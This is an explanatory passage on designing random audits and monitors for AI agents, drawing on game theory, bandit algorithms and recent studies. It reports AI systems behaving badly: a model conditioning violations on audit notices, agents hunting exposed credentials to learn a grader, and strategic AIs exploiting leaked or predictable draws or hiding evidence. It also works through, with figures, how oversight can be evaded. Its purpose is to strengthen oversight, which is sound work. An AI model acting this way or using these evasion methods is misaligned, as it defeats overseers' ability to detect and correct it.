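All these calculations start from estimates, and an overseer with new monitors may have no detection rates. It can learn the probabilities as it goes, using an adversarial bandit algorithm. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because they resemble the position of a gambler who chooses among several machines and sees only the chosen one's payout. In the adversarial version, the payouts needn't follow any fixed pattern, and an opponent may even set them. The algorithm therefore suits an overseer who sees only the drawn monitor's verdict while the AI adapts.

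Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the standard algorithm, Exp3, in 2002. Each of the *K* monitors starts with a weight *w*<sub>j</sub> of 1. For each output, the overseer draws monitor *j* with probability

*p*<sub>j</sub> = (1 − γ)*w*<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> + γ/*K*,

where γ is a small number that keeps every monitor in use. If the drawn monitor flags a violation and an engineer confirms it, the monitor scores 1/*p*<sub>j</sub>. Otherwise it scores zero. The overseer then multiplies the monitor's weight by e<sup>γ × score / *K*</sup> and moves on to the next output.

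Dividing by *p*<sub>j</sub> corrects for some monitors being drawn more often than others. A monitor drawn a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the chances to catch violations, so each catch counts four times. On average, its total score equals the number of violations it would have caught by reading everything. The overseer doesn't need to know what the monitors missed, because a missed violation and a harmless output both score zero.

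Regret is the gap between what the algorithm catches and what the best single monitor would have caught on the same outputs. If that best monitor would have caught at most *g* violations, and the overseer sets γ to suit, Exp3's expected regret is at most

2.63 √(*gK* ln *K*).

Suppose the company starts with monitors A and B, knows nothing about them, and has 40 violations a day. After 30 days and 1,200 violations, the regret is at most 107 catches, or 9% of violations. After a year and 14,600 violations, it is at most 374 catches, or less than 3%.

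This also gives a guarantee against a strategic AI. Whatever mix of violations 1 and 2 the AI commits, either A or B alone would catch at least 55% of them. Exp3 therefore catches at least 55% minus the regret, or at least 46% after a month and 52% after a year. Against the earlier non-strategic AI, A alone catches 83% and the 5/12 draw catches 55%, while Exp3 catches at least 74% on average over the first month.

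The bound holds on average even if the AI reacts to earlier draws, as long as it can't predict the next one. But the bound is relative to what A or B would have caught among the violations that actually happened, and the AI might have behaved differently if the company had always used A.

Learning is also slow when violations are rare. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin guarantees 50% from the first day, and Exp3's guarantee takes about three months to exceed that. Exp3 usually does better than its bound, but an overseer with even rough estimates of the detection rates should probably start from those.

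Exp3 can't fix a shared blind spot, because it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best monitor in the pool. It can help against favouritism, since a monitor that never flags the AI scores nothing, and its share shrinks towards γ/*K*, or about 1% in the one-month example. But a monitor that flags trivial violations and ignores serious ones would keep its share, so the overseer should score each catch by the harm it prevented.

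## Whether to announce what will be checked

An overseer that commits to random checks still has to decide how much to reveal about where it will check and what it will look for. If it keeps this secret and has few checks, it can spread them so thinly that they deter nothing.

### Why thin checking can fail

Suppose the software company sorts its 4,000 daily changes into 100 classes of 40, such as payment code, login pages and database queries. It can run 400 checks a day, enough to cover 10 classes completely, and a check always finds a violation if there is one. The AI gains 1 from a violation that gets through and loses 5 from one that a check finds. At a checking rate of *p*, the AI's expected gain from a violation is 1 − 6*p*, so the company needs a rate of 1/6, or about 17%, to deter violations.

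If the company spreads its checks evenly, it checks 10% of each class. A violation is then worth 0.4 to the AI in every class, so the AI violates whenever it can. The company catches 400 violations a day and misses 3,600.

Now suppose the company announces that it will check 60 named classes at a rate of 1/6 and ignore the other 40. This also takes 400 checks. The AI complies in the 60 classes and violates in the rest, so 1,600 violations get through. (At exactly 1/6 the AI is indifferent, but the company could cover 59 classes at a slightly higher rate.)

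The plan works only because the AI knows the list. If the company chose the 60 classes at random and told nobody, the AI would see a 60% chance that a class is on the list and a 1/6 chance of a check if it is. The overall chance of a check would again be 10%, so the AI would violate everywhere. Checking 10 classes completely would deter violations in only those 10.

Concentrating the checks makes sense only when the budget is too small to deter violations everywhere. If the AI lost 9 from a detected violation, the checking rate needed for deterrence would be 10%, and spreading the checks evenly would deter violations in all 100 classes.

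Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a similar argument about when a school should tell students exactly what a test will cover. Suppose a test covers 10 of 100 topics and each topic on it is worth one point. If the 10 are secret, learning any one of the 100 topics is worth 0.1 points on average. A student who can learn a topic with effort worth 0.05 points will learn all 100. A student who needs effort worth 0.3 points will learn nothing, but would learn the 10 topics if the teacher named them. Lazear therefore recommends exact requirements for students who find learning hard and a vaguer standard for more able ones. This suggests that an overseer should keep the list of what will be checked secret if the AI gives up little by complying, and publish it if the AI gives up a lot.

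### Random crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) applies the idea to policing. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain that the police will catch them, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police choose whom to check at random, all 50 commit crimes. Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Then only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit crimes. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example, so the reduction comes entirely from concentrating the checks and announcing them.

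In the general model, citizens differ in how much they gain from crime. Concentrating checks helps if the first few deter hardly anyone and later ones deter many, as in the company's case, where a rate of 16% achieves nothing and 17% is enough. Spreading checks evenly is better if the first few deter the most people. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two checking rates.

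Eeckhout and colleagues test the theory on speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where the police announced some of their radar controls in advance. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets from 2000 to 2003. Because the announced controls rotated between roads fairly mechanically, the researchers could compare warned and unwarned drivers to estimate how much extra enforcement deters speeding. They conclude that a little more enforcement would have saved lives worth about as much as it cost.

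An overseer could learn from its own announcements in the same way. If it chooses at random which classes to announce, the difference in violation rates between announced and unannounced classes shows how strongly checks deter violations, without anyone having to guess the AI's gains and losses. The overseer would have to examine some outputs from the unannounced classes afterwards, which uses part of the budget.

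An earlier draft, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), also considers police who care mainly about undetected crimes, as an overseer might if it can undo any violation it finds. Crackdowns look worse by this measure, because every crime in the unwatched group goes undetected. For example, suppose citizens' gains from crime are spread evenly between zero and the size of the penalty. If the police check each person with 50% probability, a quarter of the population commits an undetected crime. If they check half the people for certain and ignore the rest, half the population does. In the company's example, announcing still leads to fewer undetected violations, 1,600 against 3,600.

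Crackdowns are also less useful against crimes that need several people, if catching one of them stops the crime. An AI's violation might likewise need two separate code changes. Checking every change with a 10% probability would then catch at least one of the two 19% of the time, which is above the required 17%, so the company would have no reason to concentrate its checks.

A shortage of people to deal with offenders, however, strengthens the case for crackdowns. The Belgian police could process only a limited number of tickets a year, and drivers who expect a radar control rarely need to be ticketed. In the company's case, spreading checks evenly gives engineers 400 violations a day to deal with, while the announced plan gives them none.

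### When violations can move

Crackdowns work only if offenders can't easily switch to the group that nobody is watching. The police in the example would achieve little if people could change their eye colour. On highways it is reasonable to assume that drivers can't easily switch, because a detour around a radar control would usually take more time than the driver saves by speeding.

With an AI, much depends on why it violates. An agent that cuts corners to finish its assigned task has a separate reason to cheat in each class, since cheating on a database query won't get the payment code written. Announced checks on payment code would then reduce cheating there without increasing it elsewhere. But an AI that wants to leave a security hole somewhere in the product can put it in any class, so it will choose one of the 40 that the company doesn't check. Neither plan deters this AI, but checking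 all classes evenly catches 10% of its violations, while the announced plan catches none.

In intermediate cases, the AI can move a violation but gains less from it. A hole in an internal tool, for example, may be less useful than one in the login page. Suppose moving a violation reduces the AI's gain by half, from 1 to 0.5. The company can stop violations from moving by checking the remaining classes at a rate of 1/12, since a moved violation is then worth 1 − 6/12 − 0.5 = 0. That leaves enough checks to cover only 20 classes at the full rate of 1/6, instead of 60. If moving reduces the gain by 0.4 or less, concentrating the checks doesn't deter violations in any class, and the company should go back to checking evenly.

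An overseer often won't know which case applies, and the early results of an announcement can be misleading. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) warns against judging enforcement by its immediate effects, before the people it targets have time to adjust. A fall in violations in the announced classes is good news only if violations don't rise in the other classes over the following weeks.

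If violations can shift freely between options, the overseer should leave no option much more attractive than the rest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for an agency that pays benefits to many applicants, who may lie about what they are entitled to. The agency commits to an audit rate for each type of claim, and the applicants know these rates. Applicants who lie all choose the false claim that pays best after allowing for the risk of an audit.

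Suppose there are three benefit levels, paying 100, 200 and 300, and a liar pays a penalty of 400 if the agency audits the claim. The agency can deter lying by auditing slightly more than 25% of claims for 200 and slightly more than 50% of claims for 300. A false claim at either level is then worth slightly less on average than the 100 that applicants at the lowest level get by being honest. Auditing 37.5% of claims at both levels would not work, because a false claim for 300 would still be worth 300 − 0.375 × 400 = 150 on average, so everyone entitled to 100 would make one.

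The agency keeps only the choice of individual claims secret, and it gains nothing by hiding the rates. Das and colleagues also consider a rule that adjusts the rates after the agency sees the overall pattern of claims. They prove that adjusting the rates doesn't help if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments from one benefit level to the next, and if no single applicant can affect the overall pattern. The second condition is reasonable for thousands of independent applicants but doubtful for one AI that writes all of a company's code.

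### Keeping the scoring rule vague

An overseer can announce that it will check an output without saying how it will score the output. In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service exams, so that candidates would have to study the whole field. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this works. In the paper's model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier.

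Ederer and colleagues prove that an employer cannot get both kinds of worker to work on both tasks by letting them choose from a menu of published linear pay rules, which pay a fixed rate for measured performance on each task. A rule meant for one kind of worker has to pay more for the task that worker finds harder, in proportion to how much harder it is, or the worker will put no effort into it. But the other kind of worker finds that task easier, and so will choose the same rule and do only the better-paid task.

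Instead, the employer can commit to a coin toss between a pay rule that favours one task and a pay rule that favours the other. A worker who dislikes risk will spread effort across both tasks to avoid neglecting the one that turns out to pay well. However, the employer must pay the worker more to accept the extra uncertainty.

Secrecy is worse for the employer than announcing what will be checked if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. Secrecy is most likely to be better when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and when the employer can measure performance accurately.

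It's doubtful that an AI would dislike risk in this way. A model that maximizes its average score would treat the coin toss as a single rule with equal weights, and put all its effort into the easier task. This is one reason to be cautious about randomly dropping criteria in training. The draw between monitors A and B doesn't have this problem, because it raises the lowest average detection rate available to the AI, which affects even an AI that cares only about averages.

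### Secret benchmarks

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to benchmarks, where the strategic side is the developer, which trains its models to score well. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs but has tests for only some of it, and the developer may know of important tasks that the evaluator has never considered. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else.

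Suppose the evaluator instead scores each model on one task drawn at random from a private set. The developer will prepare for every task it thinks the set might contain, including some the evaluator doesn't have. The evaluator benefits because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer that knew what was in the set would prepare only for those tasks, whether or not the draw was secret.

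Truong and colleagues prove that, under this arrangement, society loses at most 4*B* times the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance. *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task, and the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.05, the developer's model will score at most 0.2 below the best possible model when tasks are weighted by their real importance. Secrecy therefore works best when the developer understands what society needs and expects the test to reflect it.

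However, the score from a single task is very noisy. Averaging over *k* tasks divides the variance by roughly *k*, but the developer also sees *k* tasks in every round. With 400 possible tasks and scores from 0 to 1, the upper limit on the loss after *m* draws becomes 4*m*/(*m* + 400). After 34 rounds of four tasks each, this limit exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer guarantees anything.

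The evaluator can compensate for these leaks by adding tasks in areas it has neglected. Truong and colleagues simulated this over 200 rounds, using tasks based on how 48 AI models had answered MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator started with tests for only four of eight underlying skills. When it never corrected this gap, the developer's models drifted steadily further from what society needed, and they drifted faster if the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When it kept making corrections, the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

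The simulated evaluator could add tasks more easily than a real one can. HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 tasks in five years. An overseer with a secret list of criteria for its monitors would probably have the same trouble adding new ones, which it would need because an AI or its developer can learn something about the list from every verdict it sees.

### Tests that look like real work

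An overseer can also hide from the AI whether a task is real or a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI that may not share the overseer's aims. The overseer can't punish the AI, but can test it and refuse to deploy it. If an AI with different aims could recognise tests, it would behave well in all of them and misbehave once deployed, so the tests would be useless.

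Suppose instead that the AI can't tell a test from the real task and remembers nothing of earlier ones. The overseer runs *N* tests and deploys the AI for one real task only if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned AI gains *R* by misbehaving in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets zero if the overseer never deploys it. Since every task looks the same, it has to behave well with the same probability *p* each time. Its average payoff is

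*p*<sup>*N*</sup>(*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*),

which is highest when

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

If *R* is 4 and there is one test, the misaligned AI behaves well 40% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of passing. With ten tests, it behaves well 73% of the time but has only a 4% chance of passing all ten. An AI that passes still behaves well in the real task 73% of the time. The tests therefore expose most misaligned AIs and partly restrain the few that pass.

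The AI may notice clues about whether a task is real or a test. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will expose almost every misaligned AI, as long as every clue the AI could see appears in tests at some minimum rate. A single feature that appeared only in real work would violate this condition, because the AI could behave well until it saw that feature.

An overseer that can't make the AI forget earlier tasks can draw the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A misaligned AI's best strategy is then to misbehave at the first opportunity, and the overseer catches it 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the draw is 0 and the overseer has to deploy an AI it has never tested.

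This makes the plan hard to carry out. Suppose the overseer thinks the AI is too likely to be misaligned to deploy without testing, and can back out regardless of the draw. After 99 tests, the AI would know that the next task was real, and a misaligned one would misbehave, so the overseer would refuse to deploy it. The AI would then know that a real task could come after at most 98 tests, and the same reasoning would apply at each earlier step, back to the start. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, a random number of tests is no better than no tests. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks, the overseer can still expose misaligned AIs without commitment.

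The model also assumes that the overseer can build realistic tests and always recognise bad behaviour in them. Chen and colleagues point out that both may be hardest for long tasks with high economic value. A software company could come closer to meeting these conditions by planting short coding tasks among its agent's ordinary work, each with a way to cheat that the company's engineers fully understand.

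## Generating the draw and keeping it secret

An overseer can safely publish the odds of its draw. In the two-monitor example, the software company catches 55% of violations even if the AI knows that the company draws monitor A with probability 5/12 and monitor B otherwise. But the AI must not know which monitor will read the change it is working on.

Suppose the AI always finds out before it acts. When the company draws A, the AI commits violation 2, which A catches 20% of the time. When the company draws B, the AI commits violation 1, which B catches 30% of the time. The detection rate is then

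5/12 × 0.2 + 7/12 × 0.3 = 0.258,

which is lower than the 0.30 from always using B. Against an AI that knows which monitor it faces, A is simply the worse one, and the draw still gives it 42% of the changes.

If the draw leaks with probability *x*, the detection rate is

(1 − *x*) × 0.55 + *x* × 0.258 = 0.55 − 0.292*x*.

Drawing at random therefore beats always using B until *x* reaches about 0.86. For smaller leaks, no other split between A and B does better, so the company doesn't need to adjust its odds. Above that point, it should always use B.

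Vague hints have a similar effect. If the AI gets a hint that is right 75% of the time, whichever monitor the company has drawn, the detection rate is 0.40, the same as if the AI learned the exact draw half the time. Always using B becomes the better choice only when the hint is right more than about 93% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the AI violates equally often whichever monitor it expects, so it may overstate how robust the draw is. An AI that can choose when to violate could wait until it knows that A is reading, and the company would then catch only 20% of its violations, however rarely the draw leaked. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, this AI would still comply if the company checked every change. To make the AI indifferent between complying and violating, the company would have to check 50% of changes, compared with 18% when the draw stays secret and 33% when the company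 always uses B.

A leak about whether a check will happen does more damage. In the basic inspection game, the company deterred every violation by checking 21% of changes at random. If the AI knows in advance which changes the company will check, it can violate in the other 79%, which is 3,160 violations a day. Even if it knows this for only one change in ten, it can commit 316 violations a day without risk, and the company's checks will keep finding nothing.

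### Draws that give each other away

In most models of security patrols, the attacker knows how likely each site is to be guarded but not the day's schedule. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, study an attacker who also sees whether one particular site has a guard. In their example, a defender has two guards for four sites. At sites 1 and 2, the defender gains 1 by stopping an attack and loses 2 by failing to stop it. At sites 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 by stopping an attack and loses 1 by failing. Without a leak, the defender should guard sites 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and sites 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, for an average payoff of zero whichever site is attacked.

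Now suppose the attacker can see site 1. If the guards always work as a pair, either at sites 1 and 2 or at sites 3 and 4, the attacker can infer the whole schedule from site 1, and the defender's average payoff falls to −4/3. If the defender mixes the pairings but guards each site as often as before, the payoff falls only to −8/9. The best plan keeps one guard permanently at site 1, so that the attacker learns nothing by looking there, and moves the other among the remaining sites, for a payoff of −1/3.

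An overseer could give a conspicuous monitor a fixed share of the work and draw at random only among the monitors that the agent can't observe. For example, a company could do this with its engineers if the agent can easily tell when they are on duty.

If the overseer makes one draw for a whole batch, an early verdict can reveal which monitor will check the rest. Suppose the agent makes ten changes in a task, and the overseer draws one monitor for all ten. If the verdict on the first change reveals the monitor, the detection rate is 0.55 for that change and 0.258 for the other nine. The average is 0.29, slightly worse than always using B. With a fresh draw for each change, the detection rate stays at 0.55 even if every verdict reveals which monitor wrote it.

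### Estimating violations from a random sample

The overseer can also use random checks to estimate how often the AI commits violations. If the overseer checks each change with a probability of 20% and finds 8 violations in a day, it can count each one five times and estimate that there were 40. If it checks payment code with a probability of 50%, each violation it finds there counts twice. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting because it divides the count for each violation by the probability of checking that output. The Exp3 algorithm uses the same correction when it scores monitors.

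Let *V* be 1 if the AI commits a violation in a given task, and let *B* be 1 if the overseer audits that task, which happens with probability ε. Both are 0 otherwise. The estimate for each task is *VB*/ε, which on average equals the true violation rate if *B* is independent of *V*. This requires no other assumption about the AI, so the estimate works even if the AI's behaviour changes from day to day, provided that audits identify violations correctly.

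In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulate a leaked draw, which means *B* is no longer independent of *V*. An agent summarises a user's email, and one email contains a planted instruction to forward a security code to an outside address. The overseer audits 20% of tasks. The agent knows the draw and forwards the code only when it is not being audited. It attempts the violation in 79.2% of 500 tasks, but the overseer estimates a violation rate of 0.0%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 6.1%.

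### How large the error can get

Let μ<sub>1</sub> be the violation rate in audited tasks and μ<sub>0</sub> the rate in unaudited ones. The true overall rate is εμ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − ε)μ<sub>0</sub>, but the estimate comes out at μ<sub>1</sub> on average, because the overseer only ever sees audited tasks. It is therefore too low by

(1 − ε)(μ<sub>0</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub>).

The gap between μ<sub>0</sub> and μ<sub>1</sub> depends on how well the agent can tell the two kinds of task apart. Zhu and colleagues measure this by the audit distinguishability *D*. It is the total variation distance between what the agent can observe before its action takes effect in an audited task and what it can observe in an unaudited one. *D* is 0 if the two look the same and 1 if the agent can always tell which is which. A hint that is right 75% of the time in both cases gives a *D* of 0.5. (For the draw between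 A and B, *D* can take the place of *x* in the formula 0.55 − 0.292*x*, whatever form the leak takes.)

Since the agent can base its decision only on what it has observed, μ<sub>0</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub> is at most *D*. The estimate is therefore too low by at most

(1 − ε)*D*.

An agent that makes the best use of its information reaches this limit. In the email simulation, *D* is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the largest possible error is 80 percentage points, close to the simulated 79.2.

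If the overseer knows that *D* is at most δ, it can correct for the leak by adding (1 − ε)δ to its upper limit on the violation rate. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only audit results can do better. They also warn that the overseer has to get δ from the system's design, because tests can reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

This is a serious problem when violations are rare. If the company checks 20% of its 4,000 daily changes and the AI commits 40 violations a day, a *D* of only 0.0125 is enough for all 40 to fall in unchecked changes. One test in *Blindfold*, which used 1,000 pairs of audited and unaudited runs, could be expected to detect a leak only if *D* was at least about 0.07. A leak of that size could hide 224 violations a day.

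### What a real model did

The simulated agent is a worst case. Zhu and colleagues also tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 560 combinations of an office task and a planted instruction. The planted text included an instruction to skip the violation if an audit notice appeared. They ran each combination once with a notice and once without, so the model could always distinguish the two cases, and *D* was 1.

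The model attempted the violation in 22.1% of cases without a notice and 14.6% of cases with one. This gap of 7.5 percentage points is less than a tenth of what *D* would allow. At an audit rate of 20%, the estimate would be 6 percentage points too low, compared with a possible maximum of 80.

The model was therefore bad at exploiting the leak, even with explicit instructions. On the 136 combinations where the planted text had worked in an earlier screening, the notice cut the model's violation rate from 67.6% to 54.4%. When the planted text didn't mention audits, the notice had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, so it is unclear whether models exploit such leaks without being told to.

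More capable models might follow the condition more reliably, or they might ignore planted text altogether. GLM-4.6, another model in the study, never carried out the planted instruction in the 415 runs that finished. An AI with its own reason to commit a violation wouldn't need a planted instruction, but the experiment didn't test such an AI.

Even the small gap made the overseer's figures wrong. In a live run of 4,000 tasks with visible notices, the overseer's upper limit for the violation rate ended at 19.0%, below the actual rate of 20.5%. In a second run with the same schedule of tasks and audits but no notices, the upper limit stayed above the actual rate throughout. The researchers chose this way of calculating the limit after the run, and the test they had planned for the first 3,000 tasks gave a weaker result in the same direction.

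### Why more audits don't repair a leak

An overseer that suspects a leak might audit more tasks, but the error falls only in proportion to the share of tasks left unaudited. If *D* is 1, the overseer has to audit 95% of tasks to be sure that the error is at most 5 percentage points.

The extra audits also make the overseer more confident in a wrong estimate, because at ordinary audit rates the margin of error shrinks faster than the bias. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of audits. The table applies gpt-4.1-mini's violation rates to 4,000 tasks with visible notices.

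| Audit rate | True violation rate | Average estimate | Average upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 21.7% | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 14.6% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the average upper limit is above the true rate only because the margin is wide. At 20% and 50%, the overseer would report a limit that is too low, with no sign of the error. Collecting more data makes this worse. With the same leak, the limit starts to fail after roughly 4,900 tasks at an audit rate of 5%, and after roughly 1,600 at 20%.

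The overseer should therefore spend its effort on closing the leak before it pays for more audits.

### Keeping the draw out of the agent's view

The simplest remedy is to wait until the agent can no longer change an output before drawing a monitor to check it. The agent then can't adapt the output to the draw, even if it later learns the result. Offline monitors already have this advantage, as long as nobody decides beforehand which transcripts they will read.

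Code changes suit this approach particularly well. The company can wait until the agent submits a change, make the draw, and hold the change back until the monitor has read it. The agent then can't react to the draw, and the monitor can still keep a violation out of the product. An agent that sends emails or moves money is harder to supervise, because its actions take effect before a later check could prevent the harm. Delay is also a problem for checks that need information the overseer isn't allowed to store, or that the action itself changes.

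If the check must run before the action, the overseer should keep it silent, so that the agent gets an identical response with or without a check. In simulations based on the measured behaviour of gpt-4.1-mini, the upper limit was high enough in 99.3% of runs with silent audits, but in only 0.7% of runs with visible notices.

The overseer can't keep an audit silent if the check involves asking the user for confirmation, but it can show the same request at random in other tasks, whether or not it is auditing them. The agent will still notice the requests, but it can't learn anything about the draw from them. This also restored valid limits in the simulations. However, users have to answer some pointless questions.

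Another remedy is to make a fresh draw for each action that needs approval, once the agent can no longer withdraw the action. Even if the agent finds out about every earlier draw, it then learns nothing about the next one. The disadvantage is that the audits now measure violations per action, while the overseer probably wants to know how many tasks contain a violation.

Converting a violation rate per action into a rate per task can go badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues simulate an agent that commits one violation in each of 30% of its tasks and surrounds each violation with 99 harmless actions. Only about 1% of its actions are violations. An overseer that assumed five actions per task would report an upper limit of 5.8% of tasks, far below the true 30%. If it counted the actions and multiplied by the real average of about 31 per task, it would report 35.4%, which is slightly too high but safe.

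Neither silent checks nor fresh draws fully solve the problem when many tasks run on the same machines, because the combined checks can affect something each agent observes. Zhu and colleagues recommend isolating the tasks from one another or checking afterwards.

The overseer should also avoid any rule the agent could work out for itself, such as auditing every fifth task or auditing more after a run of suspicious outputs. If the rule uses only information the agent has, *D* is 1 even if nothing leaks. An overseer that wants to replay its draws later can compute them with a secret key.

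### When the AI can pay to learn the draw

An agent might also be able to discover the draw if it puts enough effort into looking or takes enough risk. Gans and Holden prove that in that case the audit probability has a minimum that doesn't fall as the sanction rises.

A simple version of the inspection game shows why. Suppose the AI can pay *k* to learn whether the company will check a particular change. If it learns that a check is coming, it complies and gets nothing. Otherwise it violates and gains *g*. With a checking rate of *p*, paying for the information is worth

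(1 − *p*)*g* − *k*

on average. To deter the AI from doing this, the company needs a checking rate of at least

*p* = 1 − *k*/*g*.

The loss *L* doesn't appear in this formula, because an AI that knows the draw never gets caught. If *g* is 1 and *k* is 0.2, the company has to check 80% of changes, whether the loss is 9 or 99. With a secret draw, checking 20% would be enough if the loss is 9, and 2% if it is 99.

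This is a strong objection to the combination of rare checks and severe penalties that Becker's argument favours. At a checking rate of 20%, the company is safe as long as the AI would have to give up at least 80% of its gain from the violation to learn the draw. At a rate of 2%, that threshold rises to 98%. When checks are rarer, the AI is more likely to find that it won't be checked, so it has more to gain from looking. An overseer that relies on very rare checks therefore needs to be especially sure that the draw is secret.

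The July 2026 incident suggests that agents will sometimes make this effort. Gans and Holden cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which reports that the agents searched for exposed credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked. They had read a description of the benchmark and expected a check that OpenAI's grader didn't perform. OpenAI had chosen its grader in advance, so there was something to find. If the overseer draws the grader only after the agents finish, they can't discover it by searching, and *k* is effectively infinite.

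### Language models asked to choose at random

A company where AI models already sort and route most of the work could easily ask a model to make the draw, by adding a line to its instructions telling it to pick some outputs at random.

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four models a task of this kind. Each model saw one customer request at a time and had to send about 1% of requests to a person for review, choosing them at random and regardless of content. The researchers made up the requests and gave most of them a long identifying code unrelated to what the customer wanted.

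GPT-6 Sol chose 9 of 1,008 requests with ordinary random identifiers for review, close to the target of 10. But all 9 were among the 19 requests whose identifiers fitted one of two simple patterns. In a test on 1,008 new requests, Sol chose 17 of the 18 that fitted one of the patterns and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew the patterns and could influence the identifiers could avoid review while the overall audit rate looked normal.

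The other models chose too few requests. Out of the first 1,008, GPT-6 Luna chose four, Claude Sonnet 5 chose two and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose none. When the requests had no identifiers, all four models chose none in 384 answers. They also chose none when the instructions told them not to base the selection on any field in the request. A likely explanation is that each model judged one request at a time, and "no" is the best single guess for something that should happen 1% of the time.

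Using several copies of a model doesn't make the choices independent. In a related experiment, Ezaki and colleagues had groups of four agents decide separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one third taking part. When all four saw the same identifier, 91% of the groups using Sol chose unanimously, compared with the 19% expected if the choices were independent. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of each other reduced this to 61%. Sol and two Gemini models also gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when they saw the same identifier. A monitored AI might therefore be able to predict the choices of a model from another developer, though the experiment didn't test this.

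In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) distinguishes two skills that a random choice requires, choosing good probabilities and acting on them. Foster tests the first skill with a version of matching pennies in which the player who wants to match wins more for matching on one side of the coin than on the other. As in the inspection game, a player's equilibrium odds depend only on the opponent's payoffs, so this player should still choose each side half the time.

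All six models Foster tested favored the larger prize instead. When it was four times the smaller one, they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People make the same mistake. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 96% of participants chose the larger prize. An opponent who expects this choice can win nearly every round.

When the two prizes were equal, the models chose each side about half the time, but not at random. Gemma 4 picked whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, so its choices were completely predictable. Its totals came out even because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts.

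To test the second skill, Foster told the models exactly what probabilities to use, and none followed the instructions reliably. Showing them a record of their own past choices didn't solve this. A tool that supplied random numbers helped a great deal, but most models were still exploitable when they had to choose the probabilities themselves.

A model can make better random choices without a tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random-looking string of characters and then calculate its choice from the string. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 simulates a coin toss by writing 32 characters and adding up their numerical codes, where an even total means heads and an odd total means tails. This may be good enough for adding variety to a model's answers, but it is less suitable for audits. The overseer has no guarantee that the string is unpredictable, and the model could choose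 first and then write a string to match.

Models are much better at following a random number that somebody else supplies. When Ezaki and colleagues added a field with a random draw to each request, all four models followed the draw in at least 1,004 of their 1,008 answers, even though the instructions didn't say how to use it. Only six of the draws called for a review, however, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would miss one in a large deployment.

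### Making the draw in trusted code

If a model needs a random number to choose properly, the overseer may as well let an ordinary program make the whole choice. The linear programme gives the probabilities, and a few lines of code can sample from them without the errors that models make.

Suppose the company wants to check 20% of changes and to split those checks between A and B in the usual proportions. Each time the agent submits a change, the program generates a new random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.083, the change goes to A. If it is between 0.083 and 0.20, the change goes to B. Otherwise, the change goes unchecked. The same number therefore determines both whether the change is checked and which monitor checks it.

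The program should use a cryptographic random number generator, because someone who sees enough past output from the default generator in many programming languages could predict what it will produce next. The result should go only to the chosen monitor, and not to any log, message or shared file that the agent can read before it finishes its work. People who submit outputs shouldn't be able to influence the random number.

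The code also has to be out of the agent's reach. The guarantees in *Blindfold* assume that the agent can't read the overseer's random numbers or tamper with the system that uses them. This takes some care at a company whose agent writes code, because the program that makes the draw is also software that somebody has to maintain. The company should keep it in a separate system that the agent can't edit, and have people write and review every change.

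## When the AI can hide the evidence

So far, the detection rate has depended only on the monitor and the kind of violation. An AI can also lower it through concealment, which is effort to make a violation harder to find or prove. For example, it might alter a record of its commands or work in a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. A secret draw doesn't prevent this, because a well-hidden violation may get past whichever monitor checks it.

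Gans and Holden build their model around this problem. An AI agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, and decides how much to conceal the unauthorized one. The provider, which acts as overseer, commits to a lottery over evaluators, sets the sanctions, and writes the objective it trains the agent to pursue. It wants to deter every type of agent it might face, including those with the most to gain from a violation.

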